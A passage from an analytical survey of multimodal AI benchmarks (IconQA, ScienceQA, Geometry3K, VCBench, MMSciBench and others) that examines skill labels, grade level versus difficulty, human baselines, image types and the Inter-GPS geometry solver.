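Lu and colleagues used IXL's existing tags to sort IconQA's questions into 13 skills: geometry, counting, comparing, spatial reasoning, scene understanding, patterns, time, fractions, estimation, algebra, measurement, commonsense and probability. Most of these are broad mental operations, but a few, such as fractions and probability, are mathematical topics that could equally be classed as subjects.

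A question can have up to three skills. For example, a question about how many sticks a picture shows may need both counting and simple algebra. Of all the questions, 44.50% have one skill, 48.34% have two and 7.16% have three, which gives an average of

$$1\times 0.4450+2\times 0.4834+3\times 0.0716\approx 1.63.$$

Questions with pictures as options require an average of 1.51 skills, compared with 1.73 for questions with text options and 1.81 for fill-in questions. A model's lower score on fill-in questions could therefore come from the format, the extra skills or both.

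Because most questions need more than one skill, accuracy on a benchmark can be lower than a model's reliability at any single skill. Suppose a model carries out every skill correctly 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and it has to get every tagged skill right without guessing. Its accuracy on IconQA would be

$$0.4450\times 0.9+0.4834\times 0.9^2+0.0716\times 0.9^3\approx 0.844,$$

or about 84%. Real models can guess, and CLEVR's effective questions show that a model can sometimes skip a step, so this is only a rough guide.

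If a question is tagged both "counting" and "comparing", a wrong answer lowers the model's score on both skills, even if the model counted correctly and only the comparison was wrong. Accuracy by skill is still useful for spotting weak areas, but the scores overlap and can't be read as separate measurements.

### Why skill counts are not comparable

The STEM dataset has 448 skills and IconQA has 13, but the counts aren't directly comparable because the STEM dataset's skills are types of exercise and IconQA's are broad categories. For example, IconQA has one skill called "time", while the STEM dataset has separate skills for matching times, telling a.m. from p.m. and reading a calendar. IconQA's "counting" likewise covers several of the STEM dataset's skills, including counting to 10, counting shapes in rows, and counting sides and corners.

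Some of the STEM dataset's skills differ only in the size of the numbers. One covers word problems about the greatest and least number up to 100, and another covers the same problems up to 1,000. CLIP models trained on the dataset got 76.8% of the first kind wrong and 76.0% of the second, so the two skills probably reflect the same ability, or the lack of it. Merging them would reduce the dataset's skill count by one without removing any questions.

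ScienceQA has 379 skills, of which 167 are in science. CLEVR has no official number of skills, and its questions don't determine one. Reasonable counts include 5 question types, about 25 operations and 90 question families.

More skill labels can make scores more specific but less stable. ScienceQA has only about 56 questions per skill across all three splits, so a test score for one skill may depend on a handful of questions. IconQA has about 13,500 questions per skill if a question with two skills counts twice. Its scores by skill are far more stable, but they can't show whether a model that is weak on time has trouble with clocks or with calendars.

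### A common scheme

One way out is to describe every benchmark with the same list of skills. Chervyakov and colleagues put together such a list for MERA Multi, a Russian benchmark of 18 tasks, 11 of which use images. They compared the skill lists of earlier benchmarks and merged them into a hierarchy with three main branches:

- Perception covers getting information out of an image, recording or video, such as recognising an object, locating it or reading text.
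- Knowledge covers facts that the solver must already have, from everyday common sense to expert knowledge.
- Reasoning covers drawing conclusions, including counting, mathematics, comparison, and cause and effect.

MERA Multi divides the branches further into atomic skills and maps each task to several of them. ruCLEVR, for example, covers recognising and locating objects, understanding spatial relations, identifying physical properties and counting. No image task covers recognising body poses or facial expressions.

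The scheme gives researchers a shared vocabulary, but it depends on judgement. Chervyakov and colleagues classify understanding the topic of an image as reasoning, whereas MMBench, an earlier benchmark, classifies it as perception. They define expert knowledge as specialised, exam-level or professional, and put widely shared subject knowledge, which they describe as often school-level, in a separate category. Yet their table lists two school science tasks under expert knowledge. Another team could reasonably classify the same tasks differently and get a different picture of what the benchmark covers.

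The labels also apply to whole tasks, so a score of 63% on ruCLEVR can't be split into scores for locating, counting and other skills. CLEVR's programs are more useful because they record the operations for each question.

### Whether a few skills explain the scores

All these lists are based on the assumption that many tests measure a fairly small number of skills. In *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to test this assumption and to find the skills from test results instead of choosing them by hand. They used factor analysis, which the psychologist Charles Spearman developed in 1904 to study human intelligence. If scores on several tests tend to rise and fall together, the method accounts for this with a smaller number of hidden factors.

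The team used four models that were popular in 2023, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of 23 tasks, then tested every copy on 29 tasks, including CLEVR, IconQA and ScienceQA. With the original models included, this gave 4 × 24 × 29 = 2,784 measurements. They reasoned that if training on one task helps with another, the two probably share a skill.

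The tests use different scales, so the team first normalised the scores. Let $b_{ij}$ be a model's score on test $j$ after training on task $i$, and $b_{0j}$ its score without that training. The normalised score is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{b_{ij}-b_{0j}}{\max_{i'} b_{i'j}-b_{0j}}.$$

If a model scores 40 before training, 60 after the most helpful training and 50 after some other training, the last of these counts as 0.5. A negative value means that the training did harm. The analysis then describes each test by a column of these values, $a_j$, and models it as

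$$a_j = W h_j + \mu + \epsilon,$$

where $h_j$ says how strongly test $j$ depends on each hidden factor, $W$ says how each kind of training affects the factors, $\mu$ is an average and $\epsilon$ is noise.

One factor dominated, shared mostly by image captioning and question answering tasks, and the team took it as a likely sign of general ability. After removing its effect, they found six more. One grouped three captioning tasks, and another grouped spatial tasks, including CLEVR. Two factors separated free-answer questions from multiple-choice ones, and the other two separated reading text in images from multi-step reasoning, with IconQA and ScienceQA on the reasoning side.

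These results give some support to the idea of a few shared skills. IconQA and ScienceQA cover different subjects but gave similar results, and the split between reading and reasoning resembles MERA Multi's split between perception and reasoning.

Two of the six factors arguably aren't skills, because they reflect the form of the answer. Answer length also had a large effect. Training on tasks with answers of one to three words left scores on other short-answer tests almost unchanged, with an average normalised score of −0.03. Training on tasks with answers of more than 40 words brought the average on the same tests down to −0.90. The models had probably learned to write long answers, which lowers scores when the answer must match exactly. Two tests about *New Yorker* cartoons, one asking for an explanation of the joke and one for the best caption, didn't share a factor, which Tiong and colleagues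 attribute to their different answer lengths and formats.

In response, they analysed seven free-answer tests and seven multiple-choice tests separately. Both analyses produced similar groups for knowledge, reading text, and general or spatial questions. This addresses the worry about format well, but it is less reassuring about new material. The team had made free-answer and multiple-choice versions of the same datasets, so the two analyses used largely the same pictures and questions.

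Neither the two *New Yorker* tests nor a test on spotting hateful memes was strongly linked to any of the six factors. The factors also explained only 40% of the variation for OLIVE, the team's own collection of varied user requests.

A more serious problem is that the factors may depend on the models. Tiong and colleagues checked this by finding the factors with three of the models and measuring how well they fitted the fourth. The error was 14.2 for MiniGPT-4, 16.3 for mPLUG-Owl, 63.0 for LLaVA and 85.6 for BLIP-2. When they left BLIP-2 out of the calculation, LLaVA's error fell to 25.2. They concluded that the method is robust for the three similar models and that BLIP-2 differs because it is better trained. But BLIP-2 was also by far the strongest, averaging 47.6 before the extra training, against 22.6 to 29.5 for the others. Since the factors fitted the strongest of these 2023 models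 poorly, there is little reason to expect them to fit today's much stronger models.

A model's scores on a clearly named skill can vary widely between tests. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 58%, as graded by a judge model, on ruCLEVR, much of which is about the positions and properties of objects. On the spatial benchmark in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025), it scored 0%, where random guessing gets 17% and people get 95%. A score below chance suggests a problem other than visual perception. The benchmark is contrastive, meaning it tests whether a model can tell very similar pictures and captions apart, and a model that gives the same answer to both halves of a pair can lose credit for the whole pair.

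Scores also depend on how a model approaches the questions. On the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 19%, and 51% when the prompt told it to reason step by step first. The prompt added no spatial knowledge, so at least 32 points of the gap between GPT-4o and people came from its approach.

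## Grade level and difficulty

A question's grade level is the school year for which its author wrote it. American school years run from pre-kindergarten, at about age four, to grade 12, at about age seventeen. Difficulty, by contrast, depends on who is answering. For a group of solvers $P$, a simple measure of the difficulty of item $i$ is

$$d_P(i)=1-\Pr(\text{a solver from } P \text{ answers item } i \text{ correctly}).$$

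A question's difficulty can vary widely with the group answering it, which could be fifth-graders, adults or repeated attempts by one AI model. A question about a state capital may be easy for a ten-year-old who just learned the capitals, harder for an adult who has forgotten them, and trivial for a model trained on an encyclopedia. Reading a clock face may be trivial for the child and the adult but hard for the model.

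Papers sometimes mix up grade level and difficulty. The difficulty column in Shen and colleagues' comparison table lists IconQA and the STEM dataset as "fundamental" and Geometry3K and ScienceQA as "medium". These labels seem to follow the school level of the material. They are a poor guide to how hard it is for models, since CLIP barely beat random guessing on the STEM dataset's "fundamental" mathematics.

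### The benchmarks on one scale

| Benchmark | Pre-K and kindergarten | Grades 1–6 | Grades 7–12 | College | Beyond college |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IconQA | Yes | 1–3 | | | |
| VCBench | | Yes | | | |
| AI2D | | Yes | | | |
| STEM dataset | Yes | Yes | 7–8 | | |
| ScienceQA | | Yes | Yes | | |
| MDK12-Bench | Mathematics only | Mathematics only | Yes | | |
| Geometry3K | | 6 | Yes | | |
| MMSciBench | | | 10–12 | | |
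| MMMU | | | | Yes | |
| MMSci | | | | | Yes |

VQA and CLEVR have no grade level. VCBench contains elementary mathematics questions with several pictures each, and MMSciBench covers high-school mathematics and physics. *MMSciBench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists MMSci, a separate dataset of 108,000 questions, as PhD-level.

A range of grades doesn't show how many questions each grade has. ScienceQA covers grades 1 to 12, but its questions lean towards the lower half. If $g$ is the share of test questions for grades 1 to 6, Patch-TRM's scores on the two halves and overall give

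$$58.04\,g+67.50\,(1-g)=61.42,$$

so $g$ is about 64%. The STEM dataset's mathematics questions start in pre-kindergarten, its science questions in grade 2 and its engineering questions in grade 3, so its lowest grades test only mathematics.

Grade labels also depend on the publisher. In the STEM dataset, the IXL skill "describe the effects of gene mutations on organisms" appears in grades 6 and 7, and "identify minerals using properties" appears in grades 3 and 4. VCBench and MDK12-Bench follow Chinese schools, which may not teach a topic in the same year as American schools.

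### Whether models do worse in higher grades

Shen and colleagues expected models to do worse on questions for older pupils but found no obvious drop as the grade rose. They suggested that models learn from material for all grades at once, rather than working through the grades in order as pupils do.

A simpler explanation is that the models were close to guessing on most of the dataset. Shen and colleagues graded them with IXL's SmartScore, which starts at 0, rises after a right answer and falls after a wrong one. In mathematics, random guessing scored 51.1, CLIP 52.9 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 53.5. A model that guesses does about equally badly in every grade, so its scores can't show whether the questions get harder.

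In science, where CLIP did better than guessing overall, there does seem to be a drop. The paper's appendix gives scores for 30 science skills, 14 from grades 2 to 4 and 16 from grades 5 to 8. Averaging them gives:

| | Grades 2–4 | Grades 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.2 | 26.3 |
| CLIP, no extra training | 42.9 | 26.0 |
| CLIP, trained on the STEM dataset | 67.2 | 49.6 |

CLIP without extra training scored about 16 points above guessing in the lower grades and no better than guessing in the higher ones. Training on the dataset raised both scores but left a gap of almost 18 points between them. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because the sample has only thirty skills and their scores range from 0 to 100.

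ScienceQA's results seem more confusing. Lu and colleagues report accuracy separately for grades 1 to 6 and grades 7 to 12. The table below shows selected results, with social science scores in the last column. GPT-3 and UnifiedQA are text models that received captions instead of images. Lu and colleagues trained the models in the last five rows on ScienceQA with the images.

| Solver | Grades 1–6 | Grades 7–12 | Change | Social science |
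|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 39.35% | 40.67% | +1.3 | 46.13% |
| People | 91.59% | 82.42% | −9.2 | 84.97% |
| GPT-3, two worked examples | 78.23% | 69.68% | −8.6 | 70.87% |
| UnifiedQA, trained to explain | 77.06% | 68.82% | −8.2 | 76.04% |
| VisualBERT | 62.96% | 59.92% | −3.0 | 69.18% |
| ViLT | 60.72% | 61.90% | +1.2 | 63.89% |
| Top-Down | 57.27% | 62.16% | +4.9 | 54.33% |
| DFAF | 57.12% | 67.17% | +10.1 | 48.82% |
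| Patch-TRM | 58.04% | 67.50% | +9.5 | 46.79% |

People, GPT-3 and UnifiedQA did worse on the higher grades than on the lower ones, while Patch-TRM and DFAF did much better. High-school science is unlikely to be easier for Patch-TRM than elementary science, and the last column suggests another reason. Among the five models trained with images, those weak in social science gained most on the higher grades. Most of the social science questions are probably in grades 1 to 6, where they lower the scores of Patch-TRM and DFAF.

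The mix of subjects doesn't explain why people and GPT-3 did worse in the higher grades. Social science was their weakest subject too, so a concentration of it in the lower grades should have made those grades harder for them, but they did better there. ScienceQA is therefore reasonable evidence that questions get harder with grade, even for some models, after accounting for the mix of subjects.

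GPT-4o also scores about 15 points lower on K12Vista's high-school questions than on its primary-school questions. The gap would probably be larger if both levels covered the same subjects, because the primary questions seem to be all mathematics, a subject in which models tend to do badly.

### Difficulty ratings

Some newer benchmarks rate each question's difficulty separately from its grade. The models tested on the three below date from early 2025 or earlier. Current models probably score much higher, so the score differences between kinds of question are more useful than the scores themselves.

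Zhou and colleagues label every question in MDK12-Bench as easy, medium or hard. Accuracy was 8.3 points lower on harder questions on average, but the drop varied a lot. With the six subjects weighted equally, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell about 19 points between easy and hard questions, while that of QVQ-72B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, fell only 2. In biology, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 69.0% on easy questions to 38.9% on hard ones, but GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 67.2% to 69.2%.

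The year of the exam mattered more for accuracy than the difficulty label. The questions come from exams between 2016 and 2025, and from the oldest exams to the newest, accuracy fell by 12.3 points on easy questions, 13.4 on medium ones and 11.6 on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer exams have new concepts and wording that weren't in the models' training data. Older exams and their answers have probably also been online for longer, so models may have been trained on the actual questions.

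Another of their experiments supports this. They took about 2,600 questions with images and altered both the text and the picture. They replaced words with synonyms, rephrased sentences and changed the question format, for example from multiple choice to fill-in. They also added borders to the images, inverted the colours, added noise and changed the style. A GPT-based judge removed versions in which the meaning had changed. Averaged over the six models they tested, accuracy was:

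| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 52.8% | 47.5% | 40.1% |
| Altered questions | 36.7% | 38.6% | 32.0% |
| Drop | 16.1 | 9.0 | 8.1 |

Scores fell about twice as much on the easy questions as on the others, and after the changes the easy questions were no longer the easiest. Much of the models' advantage on them therefore seems to depend on the questions' original form. Familiarity with that form is probably only part of the reason, because inverted colours and noise make any picture harder to read, and changing a multiple-choice question to a fill-in removes the chance of guessing the right option.

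Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and a small Qwen model the relevant knowledge points along with each question. This raised accuracy by 6.9 points on easy questions, 6.0 on medium ones and 2.1 on hard ones. Missing facts seem to explain some of the errors on easy questions, while the hard ones need reasoning that a list of facts doesn't supply.

MMSciBench has the most carefully documented ratings of the three. Twelve high-school teachers, each with at least five years' experience, rated questions from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). At least three teachers rated each question, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ye and colleagues say they also adjusted the ratings to fit pupils' test scores. They then kept only questions rated 0.7 or higher, which left 4,482.

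Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 63.77%, the highest of the five general models tested on the whole set. It scored 73.21% on questions without an image and 36.93% on questions with one, although teachers had rated all the questions at the hard end of the scale. Their ratings therefore don't reflect how much harder the questions with images were for this model. The same questions could also be much easier for a different model. On the mathematics questions with images, OpenAI's o1 scored 67.40%, compared with 33.70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 37.64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

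A question rated 0.7 may also be easier than the rating suggests. In one physics question with that rating, a horizontal force of 10 N pulls a 5 kg object from rest across a frictionless surface for 3 seconds, and the first part is to find the work done. The acceleration is 10/5 = 2 m/s², the distance is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 m, and the work is 10 × 9 = 90 J. This is a routine high-school physics exercise.

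In *Benchmarking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with Explicit Visual Dependency*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave each VCBench question a difficulty coefficient between 0 and 1, and called questions up to 0.35 easy and those from 0.75 hard. All six models in their comparison did better on the hard questions than on the easy ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, scored 25.93% on easy questions, 45.49% on medium and 55.11% on hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that the easy questions depend on spotting patterns, while the hard ones need calculation and structured reasoning, which may be easier for models.

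VCBench's difficulty labels may be reversed. Its questions come from Chinese textbooks, and in Chinese schools a question's difficulty coefficient usually means the average share of the marks that pupils earn on it, so a high number marks an easy question. The published percentages match a split of exactly 27 easy, 1,174 medium and 519 hard questions, which would be a very strange mix for elementary textbooks. Reversing the labels would give 519 easy questions and 27 hard ones, and the models would have done best on the easy questions, as one would expect. Until someone checks the source of the coefficients, these results are poor evidence that models do better on hard questions.

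### Elementary mathematics with several pictures

VCBench is better evidence that a low grade level doesn't guarantee a high score. It has 1,720 multiple-choice questions, averaging 3.9 images each, from mathematics textbooks for grades 1 to 6. Typical questions ask which drawing shows a left hand, which flat pattern folds into a cube, or which clock shows a time just after eleven. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose questions that need no specialist knowledge.

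On VCBench's elementary questions, people scored 93.30%, random guessing scored 29.83%, and the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 49.77%. The same model scored 56.4% on MDK12-Bench's questions with images, most of which are probably for grades 7 to 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46.6% on VCBench and 46.7% on the MDK12-Bench questions. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different question formats, but neither model scored higher on the elementary questions.

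Part of the difficulty came from how the models received the images. When Wang and colleagues combined each question's text and images into one picture, the score of Qwen-VL-Max, a commercial Alibaba model, rose from 47.03% to 57.03%. Most of the 23 general models improved, but some designed to handle several images did worse.

Models also make different errors on elementary picture questions than on high-school questions. Wang and colleagues sorted the mistakes of four strong models by hand and found that misreading the picture was the most common kind for all of them, making up about 62% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors. Calculation mistakes made up only about 4% to 7%. Ye and colleagues analyzed 40 MMSciBench questions that every model had failed, and attributed 77.1% of the errors to faulty reasoning and 7.5% to misreading the picture. Half of those 40 questions had no picture, and the two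 teams used different categories, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that elementary picture questions and high-school science are hard for models for different reasons, and that a single scale from easy to hard can't capture both.

### Human baselines

Researchers often report a human score alongside a model's score, and who the humans were can matter as much as which model they tested.

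| Benchmark | Written for | Source of the human score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IconQA | Pre-K–3 | Crowd workers, some with their children | 93.6–95.7%, depending on format |
| ScienceQA | Grades 1–12 | Crowd workers with at least a high-school education | 88.4% |
| STEM dataset, SmartScore | Pre-K–8 | IXL's threshold for excellence | 90 |
| STEM dataset, accuracy | Pre-K–8 | Seven university students | 83.0% |
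| Geometry3K | Grades 6–12 | Crowd workers | 56.9% |
| Geometry3K | Grades 6–12 | Science and engineering graduates | 90.9% |
| MMMU | College | College seniors, textbooks allowed | 76.2–88.6% |

Two groups of adults differ by 34 points on Geometry3K, so a model scoring 75% would be far above or far below the human score, depending on which group the paper used. Of these benchmarks, only MMMU and IconQA include scores from people of roughly the intended age.

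In science, the CLIP model trained on the STEM dataset scored far below the dataset's baseline for elementary students but about level with seven students whom the paper's appendix describes as PhD students. The elementary baseline is IXL's threshold, not a measured score. The reported shortfall of 54.7% is a relative difference, equal to 49.2 points. In science, the model had a SmartScore of 57.8, which is 32 points below the threshold. Its science accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 90.7% for the seven students.

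SmartScore penalises mistakes, so a solver who is right most of the time can still have a low score. The comparison with students is closer to an ordinary test, but it is very small. Testing the models on so few questions would have given unstable results, so Shen and colleagues instead used each model's average accuracy on the skill each question belonged to.

The technology baseline, 68.6%, is the average score of visitors to the quiz site Triviaplaza. CLIP scored 68.7% without extra training. Technology is the only one of the four subjects whose main human reference is a measured average.

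For ScienceQA, each crowd worker answered ten questions, and three workers answered each question. The workers' lower score on grades 7 to 12 may reflect harder questions, but adults have also had years to forget high school material. Pupils who had just covered it might show a smaller drop.

IconQA came closest to testing its questions on the pupils they were meant for. Lu and colleagues posted the test questions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and encouraged parents to let their young children answer. Participants gave their age group at the start, and again at the end with the options reordered, and had to pass four attention checks. The team removed careless or inconsistent participants, which left 54,896 of the 64,467 answers. The youngest age group gave 9,620 of the remaining answers.

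| Solver | Choice among images | Choice among texts | Fill-in | Estimation | Probability | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 3–8 | 94.6% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 78.9% | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| Ages 9–18 | 94.6% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 86.8% | 80.6% | 91.5% |
| Ages 19 and over | 97.3% | 95.8% | 94.2% | 89.6% | 90.8% | 96.3% |
| Patch-TRM | 82.7% | 75.2% | 83.6% | 98.2% | 95.7% | 55.6% |

Patch-TRM did very well on estimation and probability, which are among the hardest skills for children, and worst on spatial reasoning, which children found much easier. All of these questions are for pre-kindergarten to grade 3, so grade level can't explain the difference.

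The children's scores are surprisingly high, though. The youngest group also got 97.5% on fractions, slightly more than the 9-to-18 group. Lu and colleagues took young children's lower overall scores as a sign that most people had given their true age. But the age check only catches people who contradict themselves, and it can't detect whether a parent helped.

The pay is another reason to doubt the human scores on IconQA. Workers received 10 cents for a batch of 20 multiple-choice questions, which the team estimated from its own trials came to about $6 an hour. At that rate a batch takes one minute, or three seconds per question. Few five-year-olds could read and answer a mathematics question that fast, and adults working at that speed would make careless mistakes, especially when estimating or measuring lengths. The scores are therefore probably lower than careful adults would get, and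 may be higher than young children would get working alone.

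## Image types

Benchmarks also differ in the kinds of pictures they show, which require the viewer to extract different information. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, mainly distinguish pictures by how precisely they must be read. An approximate description of a street photograph is usually good enough, but misreading one line in a circuit diagram or a chemical formula can change the whole meaning.

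The table below has one example question for each of six image types. The chart question comes from *GRAB* (Roberts, Han and Albanie), a benchmark of questions about graphs.

| Image type | Benchmark | What the viewer must extract | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | VQA | Objects, their properties and the situation | Is this a vegetarian pizza? |
| Rendered scene | CLEVR | Exact attributes of objects and their relative positions | What color is the cube behind the cylinder? |
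| Icon drawing | IconQA | What each simplified symbol stands for, and often how many there are | How many sticks are there? |
| Illustration | AI2D | Labelled parts and the arrows that connect them | Which change in a food web would increase the number of deer? |
| Geometric figure | Geometry3K | Lengths, angles and marks such as right angles | What is the perimeter of parallelogram JKLM? |
| Chart | GRAB | Values read against the axes | What is the equation of this line? |

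Image types can overlap. A clock face in IconQA is an icon, but the solver has to read a value from it, as with a chart.

Much of the meaning in AI2D's textbook-style diagrams lies in how their parts are connected. In a food web, for example, a model may recognise the lion and the deer but still answer wrongly because it misread the direction of an arrow. Kembhavi and colleagues had crowd workers outline the drawn objects, text labels and arrows in each diagram and record how they relate to each other.

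ScienceQA has two image categories. About 14.0% of its questions have a natural image, 34.8% have a diagram, and the rest have no image. A 10-point gain on the natural-image questions would raise a model's overall score by only 1.4 points, so the overall score is a weak guide to how well a model understands photographs.

### Geometry3K's figures

In Geometry3K, most of the information is in the figure. The full text of one problem is "Find y. Round to the nearest tenth." The figure shows a triangle ABC in which AB is 32 long, the angle at C is 54°, and marks show that AB and BC are equal. A line from B meets AC at a right angle at point D, and its length is y. The solution takes three steps:

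1. AB and BC are equal, so BC is also 32.
2. The triangle BDC has a right angle at D, so BC is its longest side.
3. Therefore y = 32 × sin 54° ≈ 25.9.

The three wrong options, 18.8, 23.2 and 44.0, are the results of 32 × cos 54°, 32 ÷ tan 54° and 32 × tan 54°, so a solver that uses one of these formulas will find its answer among the options. It also can't work out y without noticing the marks for equal sides.

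Lu and colleagues describe each problem in a formal language with 91 predicates, which are names for shapes, relations and arithmetic functions. A predicate applied to particular points or numbers is called a literal. For example, `PointLiesOnLine(D, Line(A,C))` states that D is on the line AC. Annotators wrote 27,213 literals for the figures (about nine per figure) and 6,293 for the problem texts (about two per text). Roughly 81% of the recorded facts come from the figures.

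### How Inter-GPS solves a problem

Inter-GPS, the solver that Lu and colleagues built alongside Geometry3K, translates the text and the figure into literals and then reasons only from those literals.

To read the figure, it uses a classic image-processing method, the Hough transform, to find points, lines and circles. A neural network then finds symbols and labels, and text-recognition software reads the labels. Next, the program has to decide which symbol belongs to which line or angle. It chooses the assignment with the smallest total distance,

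$$\min \sum_i \operatorname{dist}(s_i, p_{j(i)}),$$

where $s_i$ is a symbol and $p_{j(i)}$ is the part of the figure it goes with. Some assignments are ruled out in advance. For example, a parallel mark can only go with two lines of the same slope.

The solver then keeps a list of facts and applies 17 theorems written as if-then rules. When facts on the list match the "if" part of a rule, it adds the "then" part to the list. Once the list contains enough equations to find the unknown value, it solves them.

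A neural network suggests which theorems to apply and in what order. To train it, Lu and colleagues let the solver try up to 100 random sequences per problem and kept the shortest one that worked. If the suggested theorems aren't enough, the solver tries simple rules, such as the angle sum of a triangle, before harder ones such as the law of sines. With perfect descriptions of the problems, the solver took 7.1 steps on average using this strategy, compared with 13.2 using a random order, but accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 78.3%.

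### Separating seeing from reasoning

Lu and colleagues ran the same solver on its own reading of each problem and on the annotators' literals, which serve as a perfect reading. Only the input changed, so the difference in accuracy measures how much accuracy this solver loses to reading errors.

| | Own reading of the figure | Perfect reading of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Own reading of the text | 57.5% | 75.0% |
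| Perfect reading of the text | 58.0% | 78.3% |

Inter-GPS lost far more points from misreading figures than from misreading text. Its score rose by 17.5 points when it was given a perfect reading of the figure alone, but by only half a point with a perfect reading of the text alone.

These scores understate the gap, because Inter-GPS guesses among the four options when it finds no answer. If it solves a share $s$ of the problems correctly and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

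$$A = s + \frac{1-s}{4}.$$

*Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) lists Inter-GPS at 43.4% when it must answer without options. The formula converts this to 57.55%, almost exactly the multiple-choice score. Working backward from 78.3%, the same formula gives about 71% of problems solved, which fits Lu and colleagues' report that the solver finishes 70.06% of problems within five steps.

Inter-GPS solved about 43 of every 100 problems using its own reading of the figures, and a perfect reading would let it solve about 28 more. It could not solve the remaining 29 even with a perfect description of the figure, often because they involved combined shapes or shaded areas. It may have misread some of those figures too, so reading errors could affect more than 28 problems in 100.

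A perfect reading of the image helped more with area problems, where it raised accuracy from 30.2% to 62.3%, than with problems involving circles, where it raised accuracy from 45.5% to 61.5%.

A perfect reading of the problem helps a solver little if it reasons badly. Lu and colleagues also tested a simple neural network, which scored 26.7%, barely above guessing, when it received the text and the figure directly. It scored 35.9% when they gave it the annotators' literals instead.

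### Geometry3K scores in 2026

General vision-language models have since overtaken Inter-GPS. The scores below come from *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* and *BiNSGPS* (2026), which both introduce new solvers. "No options" means the model must produce the answer itself.

| Solver | Four options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-GPS | 57.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o | 57.1–58.6% | 34.8–46.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 74.5% | 57.4% |
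| GPT-5.2 | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.2% | 82.9% |
| SD-GPS | 90.4% | 86.4% |
| BiNSGPS | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 90.9% | |

The two papers' scores agree for some models and differ for others. Their scores for GPT-4o without options are more than 11 points apart, probably because of different prompts or marking methods. *BiNSGPS* also lists Inter-GPS at 63.5% instead of the original 57.5%. Small differences between rows therefore mean little. These models date from mid-2026 or earlier, so current ones probably score higher.

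BiNSGPS uses a specialised network to read points and lines, and a general model to read the text and the harder marks. A symbolic solver works from the combined facts. If it finds a contradiction, it returns the facts to the general model for correction, and if it gets stuck, it requests an additional fact. The system scored 73.3% without this feedback, 80.4% with corrections only, 77.6% with additional facts only and 90.5% with both. Misread figures and missing knowledge both seem to limit the solver, and fixing both raises the score by more than the sum of the separate gains.

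It's harder to measure how well a general model reads a figure. *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* uses Lu and colleagues' approach, in which models write formal descriptions and one shared solver works from them. The solver answered 28.5% of the problems correctly using descriptions by Kimi-K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 79.5% using those by a much smaller model trained to write them.

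Kimi-K2.5 answered 82.9% of the problems correctly when it worked on them directly, which would be very hard if it misread most of the figures. Many of its failures with formal descriptions were probably errors in an unfamiliar notation, such as a misplaced bracket or a wrongly named relation, which the solver can't handle. A score based on formal descriptions is therefore good evidence about a program designed to write them, but poor evidence of how well a general model reads figures.

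Another approach is to give a general model a better description of the figure and measure how much its score improves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geoparsing*, trained a model to describe figures and passed its descriptions to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The descriptions raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 10.1 points on Geometry3K but by only 3.1 points on SolidGeo, a benchmark of three-dimensional geometry. *CVIF* (2026) reports that descriptions in ordinary language raised the scores of five models by between 1.76 and 5.88 points on plane-geometry questions from MathVerse, chosen because the model has to get most of the information from the figure. The highest-scoring model, Qwen3-VL-32B, went from 53.73% to 58.63%.

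These gains show that the models lose some points by misreading, but the full loss is probably larger than the gains, since the descriptions contain errors too. Weak reasoning may be part of the reason Qwen3-VL-32B still missed over 40% of the questions.

### Icon645 and training on photographs

An image encoder is the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers the rest of the model can use. In 2021, most encoders were trained on photographs. Lu and colleagues expected them to perform poorly on IconQA's drawings, because a drawn giraffe has none of the texture or lighting of a photographed one.

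IconQA introduced Icon645, a dataset for training an encoder on icons. The icons came from searching Flaticon, a large icon website, for 388 kinds of object mentioned in IconQA's questions. Eleven kinds returned nothing usable, and the other 377 gave 645,687 coloured icons. The encoder learned to name the object in each icon, and the correct name was among its top five guesses 62.93% of the time.

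To see how much this helped, Lu and colleagues compared two versions of their model, Patch-TRM, on IconQA's validation questions, one with the encoder trained on icons and one with an encoder of the same design trained on photographs.

| Encoder trained on | Choice among images | Choice among texts | Fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 82.01% | 72.72% | 81.67% |
| Icons | 82.96% | 75.21% | 83.10% |

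Lu and colleagues concluded that training on similar images, in this case icons, is critical, but it raised scores by only 0.95 to 2.49 points. Removing information about the position of each piece of the picture lowered scores on questions with text options by 10.2 points, so position mattered much more than earlier training on icons.

The comparison also slightly favours the icon encoder, because Icon645 covers the objects in IconQA's questions. However, both versions were then trained on more than 64,000 IconQA questions, which may have made up for some of the photograph encoder's weaknesses. The experiment is fairly good evidence that an encoder trained on photographs can be useful for simple drawings. It provides little evidence about geometric figures or charts, which are difficult because of their exact lengths and positions rather than the need to recognise objects.

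### Graphs in GRAB

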